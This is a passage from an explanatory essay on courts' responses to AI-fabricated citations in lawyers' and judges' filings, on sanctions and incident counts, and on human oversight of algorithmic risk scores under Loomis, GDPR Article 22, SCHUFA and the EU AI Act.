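The English High Court was stricter in June 2025, when it ruled on two cases together. In *Ayinde*, a barrister acting for a homeless man had cited five invented cases against a London council. She denied using AI, but the judges concluded that she had either used it or deliberately invented the cases. They found her conduct serious enough for contempt of court proceedings but decided not to begin any. In the other case, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The client had done the research with AI and his solicitor had relied on it, which reversed their proper roles. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and said that heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical steps, because guidance alone had not worked.

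By 2026 US judges were regularly deciding how to treat lawyers who had signed a brief that someone else had written with AI. The fullest discussion is in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), a patent case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas. One lawyer used ChatGPT to find supporting cases while his mother and aunt were dying. He asked it to take "the role of a judge" and write an order in his client's favour. Four other lawyers also signed the documents. Two had not read them, a local lawyer had read them without checking the citations, and a junior lawyer had made small edits on the understanding that he was not to review his senior's work.

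Judge Julie Robinson found all five in breach. She asked whether a reasonable lawyer would have filed the documents, so the signers' good faith was no defence. Other courts disagree on this point. The federal appeals court for New York requires a finding of bad faith when a judge raises the matter without a request from the other side and the lawyer has no chance to withdraw the document.

Judges have been less consistent about penalties than about breaches, as these US orders show.

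| Court | Lawyers in breach | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Federal court, Pennsylvania, January 2026 | Two | $4,000 for the lawyer who drafted the brief; the local lawyer had to share his firm's AI policy with other lawyers |
| Federal court, Kansas, February 2026 | Five | $12,000 in total for four of them; none for the junior lawyer |
| Federal court, Delaware, 2026 | Three | $3,000 sanctions against two; none for the local lawyer |
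| Delaware Court of Chancery, 2026 | One | $2,500; none for his firm |

The Pennsylvania amount comes from Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) and the Kansas total from Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Judge Issues Public Admonition 12000 Sanctions for Hallucinations* (2026). Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports the Delaware federal order. The local lawyer took responsibility for the filing's errors, though he said he had received it at the last minute.

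Every lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it, so all of them are in breach, but each penalty is supposed to reflect how much that lawyer is to blame. This explains why the junior lawyer in Kansas paid nothing, but not how courts have treated local lawyers, whom out-of-state colleagues need in order to file. The judge in Kansas sanctioned the local lawyer even though he also received the drafts on the day they were due. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes another local lawyer who had to pay more than $14,000 towards the other side's costs, and a lawyer in Alabama who was suspended from practising before a court for three months.

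The fines are small compared with the cost of a patent case, and most of the deterrent is probably the damage to a lawyer's career. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense et al* (2026), a federal prosecutor filed a brief containing fabricated quotations and was not candid about it. The court went no further than a public reprimand because he had already suffered consequences in his career.

### Real cases that don't support the point

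*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) lists what catches each kind of error. A lawyer can find an invented case by looking up its citation in a free database, but has to read a real case carefully to see whether the brief describes it correctly and whether it supports the argument. To find out whether a later court has overturned the decision, the lawyer needs a citator, a service that tracks what has happened to past cases. If the AI has conceded a point the client could have won, only a lawyer who knows the client and the case will notice.

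The Kansas brief contained several of these errors. It cited one non-existent case and included a made-up quotation from it. It also cited *Liquid Dynamics*, a real 2006 decision, to show that courts will hear an expert who has partly misread a patent. But the appeals court in that case had approved the exclusion of expert evidence that relied on a wrong reading. Checking only that the case existed would not have revealed that it helped the other side.

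A third error was less serious. The brief attributed a sentence from a Supreme Court decision on expert evidence to a 2006 criminal case. The legal point was correct, but it did not appear in the case cited.

In the Court of Chancery case, the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected brief the day after the other side complained about invented quotations. Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, found that the lawyer had deleted the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the law. Brinsa reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The judge spared the firm because it had a policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. Those precautions were a good reason not to punish the firm, but they did not ensure that anyone read the cases.

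Misdescription of real cases is probably a growing share of the problem. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court as saying in February that the problem now often appears as false quotations or statements of law. Better tools make this shift likely, because a program that searches a real database seldom needs to invent a case but can still misdescribe one. A 2025 study found errors in 17% to 33% of answers from leading legal research tools, according to *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026). Developers have improved such tools since the tests.

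Another program could compare each sentence of a brief with the opinion it cites and flag mismatches. That would be a useful filter, and much less work than reading everything twice. But a lawyer who files the brief because the second program found nothing is still deferring to a program, and still certifies the brief.

### How many incidents are there?

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases involving invented material by late November 2026. Most involve people without a lawyer, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800. In Britain, a barrister's separate list reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

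Charlotin's quarterly count of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He credits better AI and doesn't consider the problem a major one. Meanwhile, use of AI has grown. Brinsa describes a Stanford estimate that the share of complaints filed by lawyers in one California county showing signs of AI assistance rose from about 5% in 2024 to about a third in 2026. Fewer cases despite more use would mean that the rate at which AI invents material has dropped considerably.

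The fall may be smaller than it looks. The database held 712 cases at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Adding the four 2026 figures gives 2,102, so Charlotin has probably added more than 200 older cases since, and may yet add more to the recent quarters. He also counts only errors that a court noticed and wrote about. Judges and opponents notice a nonexistent case far more easily than a misdescribed one, so the count would also fall if lawyers' errors became harder to see without becoming rarer.

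### Judges whose staff used AI

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out errors in them. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey, ruling in a lawsuit by a drug company's shareholders, had attributed quotations to cases that did not contain them. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in education. His order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law.

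Both judges explained themselves in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published in October 2025. An intern in New Jersey had used ChatGPT for research, against the judge's policy, and a law clerk in Mississippi had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Each judge said the draft had gone out before the usual review. In both offices, no one noticed that the review had been skipped until the lawyers read the draft.

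Judges have no equivalent of Rule 11. More than 300 federal judges have adopted orders or local rules on AI in lawyers' filings, according to a source quoted in TechNewsWorld's *Law Firms Grapple With Hallucinated Legal Logic, Shadow AI*. When a judge's own ruling contains false law, the usual remedy is an appeal, which the losing side must pay for. In May 2026 a California appeals court reversed a judgment in *H.C. v. Contreras*. Charlotin lists both a lawyer and the judge in that case as apparently having used AI. An invented authority is more dangerous in a ruling than in a lawyer's filing, because a court order can take someone's money or children before anyone checks it. A bill introduced in New York in November 2026 would make it misconduct for a judge to use fabricated authority knowingly or recklessly. It also covers false descriptions of real decisions, Brinsa reports.

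Guidance for judges differs on how much they may delegate:

- The US federal courts' interim guidance of July 2025 allows judges and staff to use AI but warns them not to delegate core judicial functions, such as deciding cases. Users should check everything it produces.
- In England and Wales, guidance reissued in October 2025 accepts AI for summarising text, writing presentations and administrative work. It advises against using AI for legal analysis, or for research that the judge can't verify independently. Judges remain personally responsible for whatever goes out in their name.
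- Guidelines for judges in New South Wales, Australia, which took effect in February 2025, are the strictest of the three. Judges there should not use generative AI to formulate their reasons or to analyse the evidence beforehand.

Judges in Los Angeles are testing a tool that drafts orders for them to edit. Its use would be hard to reconcile with the Australian guidelines, but it is compatible with the American guidance so long as editing a draft counts as deciding the case. That assumption is the weak point of the American approach, because a judge can correct every citation in a draft without considering an argument it left out. Judges who follow the Australian rule avoid this problem, but they also give up help that might be accurate, since language models followed the law well in experiments with federal judges' cases.

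### *Loomis* and the risk score

US courts set limits on software recommendations well before language models. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison for fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge had a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that compares a defendant with groups of past offenders. It rated Loomis high-risk on all three of its scales. Loomis appealed, arguing that he couldn't challenge a formula the company kept secret and that the score described a group instead of him.

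The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It held that judges may consider a score, for example when deciding whether someone could safely serve a sentence in the community, but the score can't be the determining factor in that decision. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison a person or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing a score must carry warnings, including that the formula is secret, that it relies on group data, and that some studies suggest it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.

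The trial judge had mentioned the risk assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record when ruling out probation. He later said he would have given the same sentence without the assessment. The Supreme Court accepted this. An appeal court usually has only the judge's own account of what influenced the sentence.

People are poor at identifying what influenced them, and the rule also has a logical problem. If the other factors are evenly balanced between prison and probation, a score given any weight will determine the sentence. There would be no point in considering a score that could never affect the outcome. In a separate opinion, the chief justice distinguished "considering" a score from "relying" on it, but the difference may only be how close the case was to begin with.

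Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia's introduction of risk scores into sentencing and found that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores received shorter ones. Such studies can show that scores influence sentences across many cases, but they don't establish that a score changed any particular sentence, which a defendant would have to show on appeal.

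### When a score counts as the decision

European law focuses on how the recipient of a score uses it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises with safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly agreed. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

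European data protection authorities said in 2017 that an organisation cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "approve" on every result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must look at all the relevant information.

The Court of Justice went further in December 2023. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, gave her a low score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave her only general information and argued that Article 22 did not apply because the lender had made the decision. The lender couldn't have explained the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated it, so if SCHUFA had been right, nobody would have owed her an explanation.

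The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every consumer loan application. Under the ruling, the legal result depends on how much the bank relies on the score in practice, even if a person there signs each refusal.

The same reasoning can apply to officials. Austria's employment service had planned to use a system that sorted jobseekers into three groups by their estimated chance of finding work, with counsellors free to change the result. Later in December 2023, the country's highest administrative court, citing *SCHUFA*, sent a dispute about the system back to a lower court. The counsellors' formal freedom to change the result did not settle whether the system was making the decision.

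Deference is hard to measure from agreement alone. If a bank refuses 980 of 1,000 applicants who score below its cut-off, its staff may be following the score, or they may have read the applicants' payslips and reached the same answer on their own. A better test, like the one in the veterinary X-ray experiment, is to compare applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it, whose finances should be nearly the same. If the bank refuses 30% of the first group and 95% of the second, the score is causing most of the refusals in the second group.

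A bank would do better to give staff information that the score lacks and time to use it, or to admit that the decision is automated and provide the safeguards. If it instead tried to avoid Article 22 by having staff overrule the score now and then, whether or not they had a reason, measured deference would fall but the decisions would get worse. German administrative law openly allows automation for some official decisions. Since 2017, an agency has been able to issue a fully automated decision if legislation permits it and the rule leaves no discretion and no room for assessment.

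### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to build "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many of those that assess credit, eligibility for public benefits or the risk of reoffending, and those that help judges research and apply the law. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

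These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that such rules require something people can't do. In a 2022 paper he examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some banned fully automated decisions, some required officials to keep discretion, and others required human involvement to be meaningful. Green then reviewed the experimental evidence and concluded that the rules fail to protect anyone, because people are bad at judging how accurate an algorithm is and at choosing when to override it. He thinks the rules also do harm, because an agency can justify a poor algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it, and can blame that official when it goes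 wrong.

Much of the evidence on bail judges and radiologists supports him, and AI misled doctors despite their training, which suggests that knowing about automation bias is a weak safeguard. But a minority of the bail judges did better than the algorithm, and doctors deciding which patients with internal bleeding to admit used information that the standard score left out. The evidence shows that oversight often fails, but it doesn't show that people are incapable of it.

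Defenders of oversight rules can reply that better design would help. Students using the Default Assistant could open the pages it cited, and they corrected most of its mistakes. Nobody could check a risk score that way if it came with no supporting information. Article 14 could be read as requiring systems to give reviewers something to check, since they can't oversee a system effectively without it.

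Agencies could also test their reviewers by planting errors for them to find. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, which measures how many the screeners catch and keeps them used to finding something. An agency would need to plant a fair number of errors to get a precise estimate. If a team catches 16 out of 20, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. If it catches 160 out of 200, the range narrows to between 74% and 85%. Testing on this scale is feasible for a benefits office with thousands of claims a month, but not for a judge who hears a few dozen complex cases a year.

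Green proposes institutional review. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then approve or reject the plan. The AI Act requires part of this. Before using a high-risk system, public bodies must assess its effects on fundamental rights and describe their oversight measures, but they don't have to show that the measures work. Adding that requirement would answer much of Green's objection and would be more useful than telling reviewers again to be careful.

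### What each has to check, and at what cost

Handing work to a machine saves effort only if checking the result is easier than doing the work. This is more often true for lawyers than for judges or officials.

| | What they must verify | What that takes | Is it cheaper than doing the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | That each authority exists, is still good law and supports the point | A lookup, a citator and reading the case | Usually |
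| Judges | The facts, the law, and whether the draft missed an argument | Reading both sides' submissions and the evidence | For narrow questions, but seldom for a whole ruling |
| Officials | That the data are right and the score suits this person | Finding facts that the score left out | Seldom |

Suppose a lawyer needs 20 cases for a brief, and finding and reading each one takes 45 minutes, or 15 hours in all. Software suggests 20 cases, and the lawyer reads them in 15 minutes each. If four are no use and the lawyer replaces them by hand, the work takes eight hours, five for reading and three for replacement. The software would still save time if 13 of the 20 were wrong. A lawyer who skips proper checking therefore has little excuse, but may be tempted to confirm only that the cases exist, which takes about 20 minutes.

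Reading is most of a judge's work. A judge who has studied both sides' arguments closely enough to notice what an AI draft omits has done nearly everything except write the ruling. Writing can also be part of the check, because judges sometimes find that they can't justify on paper a conclusion they were sure of. AI does save work on narrower questions, such as whether a lender filed within four years, where the judge can open the cited page and see the date.

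An official with a risk score has nothing equivalent to look up. The score predicts something that hasn't happened yet, and the official can't tell from one person's later conduct whether 30% was the right figure. But someone could notice errors in the information behind the score, such as an old address or a debt that belongs to someone else. The applicant can usually spot these most easily, which is a good argument for showing people the data and letting them contest the result. This helps only those who respond, and most defendants in the Los Angeles debt cases never do.
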